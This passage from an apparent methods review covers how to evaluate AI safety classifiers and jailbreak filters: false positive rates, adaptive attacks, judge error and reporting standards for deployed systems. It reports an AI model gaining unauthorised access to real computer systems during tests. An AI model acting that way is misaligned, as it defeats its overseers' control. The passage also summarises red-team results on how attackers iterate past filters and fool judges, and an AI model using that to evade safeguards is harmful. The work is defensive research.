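| Any flag on a harmless request | 9,490 | 1,415 | 1,415 / 9,990 = 14.2% |
| A flag on a request that is neither harmful nor dual-use | 9,000 | 925 | 925 / 9,500 = 9.7% |
| A flag on a request the policy allows | 0 | 125 | 125 / 8,700 = 1.4% |

The same flags give an FPR of 14.2%, 9.7% or 1.4%, depending on the definition of a false positive. Precision after the update varies even more, from 0.7% by the first definition to 91% by the last. By the last definition, the update made the classifier worse, because false positives rose from zero at launch, when the policy allowed no biology requests, to 125 now, even though users get 85% fewer fallbacks. A company could lower its policy-defined FPR by prohibiting more requests, without changing which ones the classifier flags.

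The policy-defined rate is still the right measure of whether a classifier follows its instructions, and the developers who train it need that figure. A paper that makes claims about the effect on users should report the plain rate, which also counts harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. If a paper gives only one rate, it should at least report how many flags fall in the safety margin and how many are dual-use, so that readers can work out the other rate.

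The plain rate is harder to measure because a reviewer often can't tell from the text who is harmless. A vaccine researcher and a weapons programme might send identical questions, and a classifier that reads only the text has to treat them alike. Better training can shrink the safety margin, but separating those two users takes information about who is asking. Anthropic has begun to collect this information through a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards.

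## Testing against attackers who adapt

Even with perfect labels, a TPR measured on a fixed set of attacks describes only those attacks. Attackers, unlike ordinary users, choose their words to get past the classifier. If their first attempt fails, they will change it or try another, and they will keep using whichever version works.

Suppose a test set has 20 jailbreak templates with 50 prompts each, and a filter catches every prompt from 19 templates and none from the last. Its TPR is 95%. An attacker who tries the templates in turn gets through by the twentieth attempt and then reuses the template that worked, so the TPR against that attacker falls to zero. The 95% would predict the filter's performance only if attackers picked templates at random and never learned from the results.

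Testers can imitate real attackers more closely with adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust against the defence they are testing. They usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the harmful result or the share of attack goals achieved.

### Success after many attempts

If a filter misses a share m of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

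P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |

A filter with a TPR of 95% gives an attacker with 50 attempts a 92% chance of at least one success. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a TPR of 99.9%.

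Real attempts are rarely independent. If the 5% miss rate comes from a few requests that always get through, repeating any of the others achieves nothing. If the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts succeed more often than the formula predicts. Testers therefore have to measure success after k attempts instead of calculating it from the result of one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual definition:

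success rate at k = goals with at least one success in k attempts / all goals

In one experiment, Llama 2, an older open model, received 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. None succeeded when the model gave one answer per request. When it gave 100 answers per request, a language model judged that 50% of the requests had succeeded, though some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated. The experiment tested the model's own refusals, without a filter. Repeating a prompt wouldn't normally help against a filter that reads only prompts, since the prompt would get the same score each time, but a filter that reads answers has to judge a new one at every attempt.

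Retries also make attackers easier to detect. At a miss rate of 5%, an attacker needs 20 independent attempts on average and triggers about 19 flags before the first success. At an FPR of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 600 messages a month triggers fewer than one flag a month on average. An operator who reviews accounts after ten flags could therefore stop many attackers before they succeed, unless they spread their attempts over several accounts or practise on their own copy of a public detector.

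### Twelve defences under stronger attack

From 2017 to 2020, researchers repeatedly broke newly published defences for image classifiers with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting images altered to cause a wrong label.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. The team attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

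Four of the twelve defences were filters. Protect AI, PIGuard and the second version of Meta's PromptGuard are small, publicly released classifiers, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The attacker was an automated search that used a language model and received the filter's score and verdict after each attempt. It had up to 800 attempts for each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

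| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack and was the most resistant to adaptive ones, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. That drop is consistent with the frequent false alarms Liu found when testing PIGuard on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such resistance would persist at a threshold with an acceptable FPR. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary tasks but did little to hinder attacks.

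These success rates depend on both the agent and the filter. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter, so a fixed test on that model could not have distinguished a good filter from no filter. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people because it pools many participants against a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two were less successful than the search.

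The number of scenarios broken within a stated budget is a more informative measure of a defence in such a competition than the share of submissions that succeed. That share is a poor measure because participants differed in skill and put different amounts of effort into each challenge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% when there was no filter, although the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

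The paper's conclusions don't extend to systems in which the agent commits to a plan before reading untrusted content. Nasr and colleagues left these out because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. They also consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

### What later rounds add

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026, presented at ICML) measured how attackers' success grows with the number of attempts. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another leak a secret, approve something it should reject or break some other rule. The attacking model receives each answer and can revise its input for up to 15 rounds, while the defending model has no record of earlier rounds. Three models each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests, and the defending model had no separate filter.

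| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Success was still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to limit computing costs. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

These totals alone don't prove that the attackers learned anything. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 14% of contests, which is not far from Gemini's result. The two zeros come from 315 contests each, so the true rate could still be nearly 1%. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence. An attacker with 15 attempts per contest succeeded in 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the answers to them, and in none of 36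 when it couldn't.

Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model the attacker had originally faced, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. A test set of attacks that worked on one system can therefore make another look much safer than it is. Transfer also depended on direction. Inputs developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 replays, while those developed against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

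An average over scenarios can hide a weakness that an attacker would look for. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a secret in 30 of 60 contests but never accepted a forged instruction from a supposed authority. Gemini revealed the secret in 3 of 60 and accepted the forged instruction in 26 of 60.

Memory can also help the defender. In a test on three scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. This suggests that a filter might do better if it scored a user's recent history as well as the latest message, though the study didn't test classifiers.

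### Published jailbreaks against a full pipeline

Evidence from published jailbreaks is more favourable to filters. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that jailbreak papers usually attack a model alone, although many real services also filter prompts and answers. They tested ten published attacks on seven models with six filters, and counted an attack as getting past a filter only if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

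Nearly every attack was detectable by at least one filter. One automated attack succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B with no filter. Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier, let through 8% of that attack's attempts, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, let through 1%. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

Detection by "at least one filter" is an easy standard to meet, however, because the set included the first version of PromptGuard, which caught nearly everything but also flagged all 417 harmless prompts in the test. The other filters' false positive rates ranged from 5% to 14%, with 6% for Llama Guard and 14% for o3. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

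The main difference from the study by Nasr and colleagues is that most of the attacks Xin and colleagues used were designed to defeat a model's safety training, without regard to filters. A limited query budget also ruled out extensive attempts. The attack called "Adaptive" adapts to the model, and Llama Guard flagged at least 90% of its prompts on every model. The two studies also mostly tested different threats, since Nasr and colleagues attacked filters with prompt injections.

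A filter may stop nearly everyone who copies a published jailbreak and still fail against someone who spends a day studying the filter. Which kind of attacker matters more depends on the harm. A filter that blocks insults can do its job by stopping casual attackers, but one that blocks help with weapons has to stop the few who are skilled and persistent.

### Describing the attacker

Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if the paper describes the attacker. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. A paper that tests a filter should also state whether the attacker knew the filter existed and whether they could download a copy.

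The attacker's budget matters as much as the attacker's access. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on the model Vicuna, and the first was ahead by 32 percentage points. When they limited both to five answers per request, which also meant restructuring the first method's search, the first method was behind by 50 points. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Papers should report the number of attempts, the time and the computing power allowed, and preferably success rates for several numbers of attempts. Saved transcripts make this easy. Jain and colleagues calculated success at every shorter budget from the same 15-round contests.

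When people test a classifier, reporting their hours and experience is more useful than reporting how many prompts they wrote, because a thousand prompts test the classifier differently depending on whether a specialist or an unmotivated amateur wrote them.

Papers should also report the FPR alongside robustness. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, and lowering the threshold makes almost any filter look more robust. The developer should fix the threshold before the attack begins and measure the FPR on harmless traffic at that threshold. If the developer retrains the filter on successful attacks, the old FPR no longer applies.

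### Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's cybersecurity safeguards follow the same two-stage design as the company's newer jailbreak filter. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks on known browser flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, a TPR of 99.3%, but nobody in these sessions was trying to avoid detection. The first flag came after 27 turns on average, and the 410 sessions covered only 41 flaws.

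The adversarial tests were harder. SC Media reported that Anthropic's automated attackers had 400 turns and could go back and try again whenever the classifier blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex, realistic ones. It also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

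Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after the model launched on 9 June, Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a retrained classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

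That figure is a TPR for one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect a new one. Even for the known technique, a miss rate of 1% would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success in 69 independent attempts. Anthropic adds that in the few cases that get through, the answer may lack the detail an attacker needs. The retrained classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but the announcement gives no figure for the increase, so readers can't weigh it against the improvement in detection.

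### A draft scale for severity

The Amazon case also raised the question of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless. The government had considered the report serious enough to restrict the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a separate case, in which a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards soon after launch and Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. A count of jailbreaks alone would not resolve such disputes.

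Anthropic is drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In its early version, Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of task does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability |
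| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work or remains confidential |

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores, so the Amazon technique would presumably be CJS-0, provided Anthropic's comparison with other models was fair.

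A jailbreak's severity level can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, it would have helped attackers a great deal. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score CJS-0. Papers that report a severity level should therefore include a date and list the tools used for comparison.

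The draft gives readers more information than a success rate does, but it leaves much to judgement. Because it adds the scores together, ease of use can offset a small gain in capability, which may not match the actual risk. The draft allows a level to be raised if the sum is too low, but it has no way to correct a sum that is too high. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, so outside assessment would be more convincing.

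### Errors in judging success

Testers also need a way to decide whether each attack succeeded. In agent tests, a program can often check whether the agent took the forbidden action. Jailbreak tests usually rely on an automated judge, either a trained classifier or a general language model, which has its own error rates.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 model answers. The people considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column gives the attack success rate that each judge would have produced, calculated from Gao's results.

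| Judge | Precision | TPR | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A paper could report 53% or 3% for the same answers, depending on the judge. The three language models used as judges are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so larger judges may do better. But Nguyen and colleagues found a wider gap with other judges. Attacks in low-resource languages had a success rate of 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a larger language model judged the content. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English.

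Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works only if harmful answers are about as common as in the set used to measure the precision. A correction that uses the judge's TPR and FPR avoids the problem:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The HarmBench classifier's FPR on Gao's data was about 16%. If a new defence lowered the true success rate to 2%, the rate measured with this judge would be about 18%. Multiplying that by the precision would give 15%, while the formula would give the correct 2%. The judge's error would probably be smaller in practice, because a strong defence produces many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Papers should therefore estimate the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample of the answers in their own tests.

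The more attempts an attacker makes, the more likely a judge is to record a false success. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless answers harmful, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in attacks that sample up to 10,000 answers per request. Using 6,642 human labels, it also found that several common judges were often little better than chance. The labels covered only answers that another judge had already called harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so the judges' accuracy over all answers would be higher.

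An automated attacker can also learn to fool the judge. In Gao's tests, changes that left the harmful text intact reversed between 57% and 100% of the correct "harmful" verdicts given by language model judges. The HarmBench classifier resisted these changes but failed in 21 of 30 cases when the attacker could use its weights. Nasr and colleagues saw their automated attackers exploit the scoring, and they checked every successful attack by hand. A smaller project could check a random sample by hand.

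### Cost, realism and failed attacks

Adaptive testing takes a lot of compute. The search by Nasr and colleagues, with 80 scenarios and up to 800 attempts in each, could require 64,000 agent runs for one filter and one model. But most of its successes came much sooner, with medians between 13 and 110 attempts across the combinations of model and defence, so a small laboratory could learn a good deal from 100 attempts on 20 scenarios. If even that is too much, a paper can still make a research claim about known attacks, as the Anthropic study of low-compute monitors did without adaptive attacks.

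Poor reproducibility is harder to fix because human testers differ, language-model attackers vary between runs, and companies update their models. Schwinn and colleagues avoided proprietary models partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Replaying saved attacks helps only partly, since a third of the replays by Jain and colleagues failed even against the original model. A fixed attack set can still show whether an update has reopened an old weakness, and papers can report that result beside the adaptive one.

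Few real attackers see a filter's exact score, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed generous computing resources, so critics can also object that the attackers in these tests are unrealistic. But anyone can download several of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke and read the scores directly. The human participants also succeeded without seeing the scores or knowing whether a defence was present, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. For a proprietary filter, results from attackers who see only whether a request was blocked are the most realistic, and results with fuller access show what could happen if the filter leaked.

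A failed attack doesn't prove that a filter is secure. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". If none of 300 attack goals succeeds, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, but only for similar goals and the same attackers with the same budget. Still, failure after 1,000 hours of skilled work is much better evidence that a filter is secure than failure after an afternoon. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand, and to release them in a form that other people can easily attack.

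## A reporting list, applied to deployed classifiers

Anthropic has a classifier that looks for conversations about developing nuclear weapons, based on warning signs that the US National Nuclear Security Administration compiled. In tests it caught 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). These figures don't show whether the classifier is accurate enough to block users. The true FPR could be as high as 3% if the test had 100 harmless prompts, but only 0.01% if it had 30,000. Anthropic also used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier, so the TPR on real conversations may be lower.

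Any paper that makes a claim about deployment should state what it counts as one item, who or what supplied the labels, where the test items came from and how the developers chose the threshold. The metrics it should also report depend on what the deployed system does when the classifier flags an item.

| Use of a flag | Must report | Helps | Can't support the claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | TPR and FPR at a threshold fixed before the test, with intervals; FPR on ordinary traffic and on hard negatives; success of adaptive attacks at that threshold; share of traffic covered | Flag rate on live traffic; false alarms per user or task; precision at several base rates | AUROC; F1; block rate on known attacks |
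| Rerouting to a weaker model | TPR; share of harmless requests rerouted, overall and by field; what the weaker model will still answer | Share of users ever rerouted; loss of quality in the answers | Average fallback rate |
| Human review | TPR; flags per day; precision at plausible base rates, or from a labelled sample of flags | Average precision at a stated base rate; share of harmful items that reviewers wrongly clear | Precision on a balanced test set; number of cases found |
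| First stage of a cascade | TPR of the first stage, including on adaptive attacks; share of traffic passed on; TPR and FPR of the whole system | Compute cost; FPR of the second stage on the items it receives | FPR of the first stage; product of rates measured separately |
| Research only | AUROC with an interval; result of a word-count classifier on the same data | TPR at low FPRs; log-space AUROC; test on a second data set | Accuracy on a balanced test set; p-value; effect size |

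The table pairs precision with recall because high precision does not mean that a predictor found most of the risks, as *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out. For example, a filter that flags only the most blatant harmful prompt in a million has a precision of 100%, even if it misses many other harmful prompts.

A TPR also applies only to the kind of harm tested. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on two sets of violations. On a curated set, the classifier caught 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On AgentDojo, it caught only 54% of injections and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless items. An operator who chose it to protect an agent because of the first result would miss almost half of these injections.

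The table includes rerouting rates by field because of cases like biology on Fable 5. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports that the model's API returns a machine-readable code for each refusal, so developers can count how often the filter affects their own product.

Coverage, the share of traffic a classifier runs on, is easy to overlook because a classifier runs on every example in a test set. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges there. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags. If a classifier has a TPR of 95% but runs on only 90% of harmful traffic, it catches 85.5% of all harmful traffic.

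A cascade can miss harm in its first stage without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases only shows that the TPR is probably above 47%, and the people who designed the scan knew what those cases looked like. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it left out the relevant transcripts.

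Finally, reported error rates no longer hold when a model update shifts the scores of the model's guardrail probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) proposes dividing a threshold's actual FPR by its target FPR, so that a ratio of 1 means the threshold is on target. It counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles its false positives or cuts them by at least half, since a sharp fall can mean that the probe now misses more attacks. A company could publish this ratio with each new model version with little effort.

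### The seven recommendations of Abbasi and colleagues

Abbasi and colleagues end their study of hijacked agents with a checklist for evaluating detectors. Most of it applies to safety classifiers in general, and the list above includes several items from it.

| Recommendation | Place in the list above |
|---|---|
| Report AUROC, weighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, for stated attack rates such as 1% to 10% | AUROC is required only for research claims, and the base rates go lower |
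| Describe the harmless items, and give the FPR for each kind and the recall for each attack pattern | Kept, except that a company may have reason to withhold recall by attack pattern |
| Report what share of tool calls in the test use tools seen in training, and include a test with many new tools | Needed only for detectors that read tool names |
| Fix thresholds without test data and report how they behave on each test set | Kept, with intervals |
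| Include a simple content baseline, and change the cues that an attacker controls | Baseline kept; a full adaptive attack replaces the second part |
| Pair every test on a new benchmark with a control trained on that benchmark | Needed only if the paper explains why a detector failed to transfer |
| Test released monitors in the same way, including their own decision rule | Kept |

The main difference is that Abbasi and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector. Their detectors score finished sessions for an analyst to review. When they changed one cue that the attacker controls, the recall of their logistic regression fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, but they did not check whether the altered attacks would still have worked on the agent. Only one of the eleven evaluations they audited tested adaptive attackers, and their checklist does not include such a test. Omitting it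 is hard to justify for a filter that blocks people, because they can see the block and try again.

Their lowest base rate is also too high for a general chatbot, so a paper about one also needs to report precision at base rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. At those rates, the FPR has to be accurate to a few hundredths of a percent, so the list requires an interval for the FPR and, in effect, thousands of harmless items to estimate it.

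### Anthropic's newer jailbreak filter

Anthropic's filter blocks answers and uses a cascade, so two rows of the list apply. Cunningham and colleagues report most of the metrics in the cascade row, including the share of traffic the probe passes on and the share the whole system flags. Both figures come from a month of real queries, which are better evidence about ordinary users than a benchmark.

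Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% flag rate as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper reports it as a share of all queries, and neither document separates correct flags from false ones. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, at most a fifth of the flags can be correct. Labelling a sample of a few hundred flags would be enough to estimate the actual share.

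The summary also describes the new rate as an 87% drop from the original system. This compares 0.05% with the 0.38-point rise in refusals that Anthropic reported for its first filter. But the new paper's own table gives a refusal rate of 0.073% in production for the previous generation, and against that figure the drop is 32%. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries than the final one:

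| System | Refusal rate in production | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| Single classifier for prompt and answer | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Cascade without a probe | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Final cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

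The intervals in the last column are calculated from the counts, assuming that attempts are independent. A serious jailbreak here is one that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The final system may be the most robust that Cunningham and colleagues tested, as they say, but one serious jailbreak is too few to show it. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and there would be one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the rewards and questions between rounds.

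People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets answers to all eight test questions. However, a footnote reports that the paid programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The paper doesn't report a true positive rate (TPR) in its comparison of the four systems. The best probe on its own had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on about 7,000 saved attack exchanges, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat. The researchers also combined classifiers and chose the weights on the test set, which would normally make the result look better than it is. The best combination did almost as well with equal weights, so the bias is probably small.

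Cunningham and colleagues also don't report a false positive rate on hard negatives, though they mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If 1% of queries concerned the relevant sciences and all false flags fell on them, the filter's overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean refusing up to 5% of those queries.

The table also shows that a threshold set on a public data set can produce a different refusal rate in production. The researchers set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Comparing the two designs at the same rate on WildChat therefore means comparing them at quite different rates on real traffic.

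The published numbers support the claims that the filter rarely interrupts ordinary users, that breaking it takes many hours of skilled work, and that the final system saves a lot of compute, adding 3.5% as much as the previous generation did. They aren't enough to calculate the filter's precision or to show that refusals fell by 87% in a like-for-like comparison.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

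*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of classifier at Anthropic. After each answer, Claude follows a hidden instruction to assess the conversation. It states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports that the increase is under 2% (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, 2026).

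On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1%. The labels came from a stronger classifier, a language model prompted to detect misuse, so the 78% is the share of that classifier's flags that self-assessment also raised. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those, self-assessment's true recall is between 62%, if it catches none of the conversations the stronger classifier missed, and 82%, if it catches all of them.

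The FPR is also relative to the stronger classifier. When self-assessment catches harm that the stronger classifier missed, the test counts a false positive. This probably happens, because Zhang and colleagues write that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. The test may also count some errors as correct. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned to write the assessments from examples by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. If that model and the stronger classifier are related, they may share mistakes, and the test would count Claude's copies of those mistakes as correct. Human labels on a few hundred conversations, including some that neither system flagged, would show how far the 78% can be trusted.

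An FPR of 1% would be far too high for blocking, but Anthropic uses these flags for review after the fact. If 1,000 in a million conversations were potentially harmful, the method would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, a precision of 7%. Analysts don't read every flag. According to 凤凰网, the system groups each day's flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. The relevant error rate is therefore the share of harmless accounts that reach the team. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would collect about ten ordinary false flags, so whether its account reaches the team depends on the FPR for high-priority flags alone and on how the system allows for account size, neither of which the headline figures include.

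The same method does much worse as a live filter. 凤凰网 reports that blocking on these assessments would lower attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who see a block can rephrase until something works. Offline review gives them no such feedback. The list has separate rows for blocking and review because the same classifier can have a TPR of 78% on recorded conversations but reduce successful attacks by only about a third.

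Model size also affects recall. In a test on four models, recall at an FPR of 1% rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The 96% and Fable 5's 78% presumably come from different test sets, and quoting the higher figure for the deployed system would be a mistake. The researchers also removed whole categories of harm, such as fraud, from the training data, and recall on fraud stayed above 80%, which is good evidence that the method recognises harms outside the categories it was trained on.

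Since June 2026 the method has led to real cases. One customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. But one case isn't enough to estimate recall, and a count of cases found doesn't include those that went unnoticed. The evidence supports using self-assessment as an additional source of leads for investigators, which is how Anthropic describes it.

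### Meta's LlamaFirewall

Meta presents *LlamaFirewall* (2025) as a real-time monitor that serves as a "final layer of defense" for AI agents, which is a claim about blocking. The package combines the PromptGuard 2 filter, the AlignmentCheck monitor, and CodeShield, which scans the code an agent writes.

According to the audit by Abbasi and colleagues, Meta's evaluation reports AUROC, recall at an FPR of 1%, attack success and the share of tasks the agent completes. It also includes jailbreak sets unlike the training data. This is better than most of the eleven evaluations in the audit, because recall at a fixed FPR lets readers compare input classifiers at the same rate of false alarms. But 1% is high for a filter that checks every input to an agent. False alarms add up over a task and would far outnumber rare attacks.

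Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL* reports that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 17.6% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with PromptGuard 2, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck and 1.75% with both, for a headline reduction of 90%. If the two defences missed attacks independently, the combined rate would have been about 1.2%, so they probably miss some of the same attacks. With both active, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks, which Learnopoly calls a modest drop. Task completion is a useful metric for blocking because it includes the effect of false alarms, but it also depends on how capable the agent is, so readers also need the completion rate without the defences.

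Meta measured the 1.75% attack success rate using AgentDojo's fixed attacks. When Nasr and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt to PromptGuard 2, it succeeded in 94% of scenarios. They did not attack the full package, which may resist adaptive attacks better than PromptGuard 2 alone, but Meta's evaluation did not test this.

AlignmentCheck raises many false alarms when it runs on an open model with its released decision rule. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues on AgentDojo, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model, about a third of flags would be correct. Neither model is Meta's default, and the researchers ran the monitor after the fact and without PromptGuard, so they tested the released instructions more than the product as Meta would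 deploy it. Still, the difference between the two models shows that an operator who changes the model needs to measure the error rates again.

Learnopoly also gives CodeShield a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% on labelled code samples, but doesn't report what share of the samples were insecure. Precision depends on that share, so the 96% can't be assumed to hold for other code. If half of the samples were insecure, the FPR would be 3.3%. With the same recall and FPR, precision would be about 20% in a project where 1% of the code was insecure.

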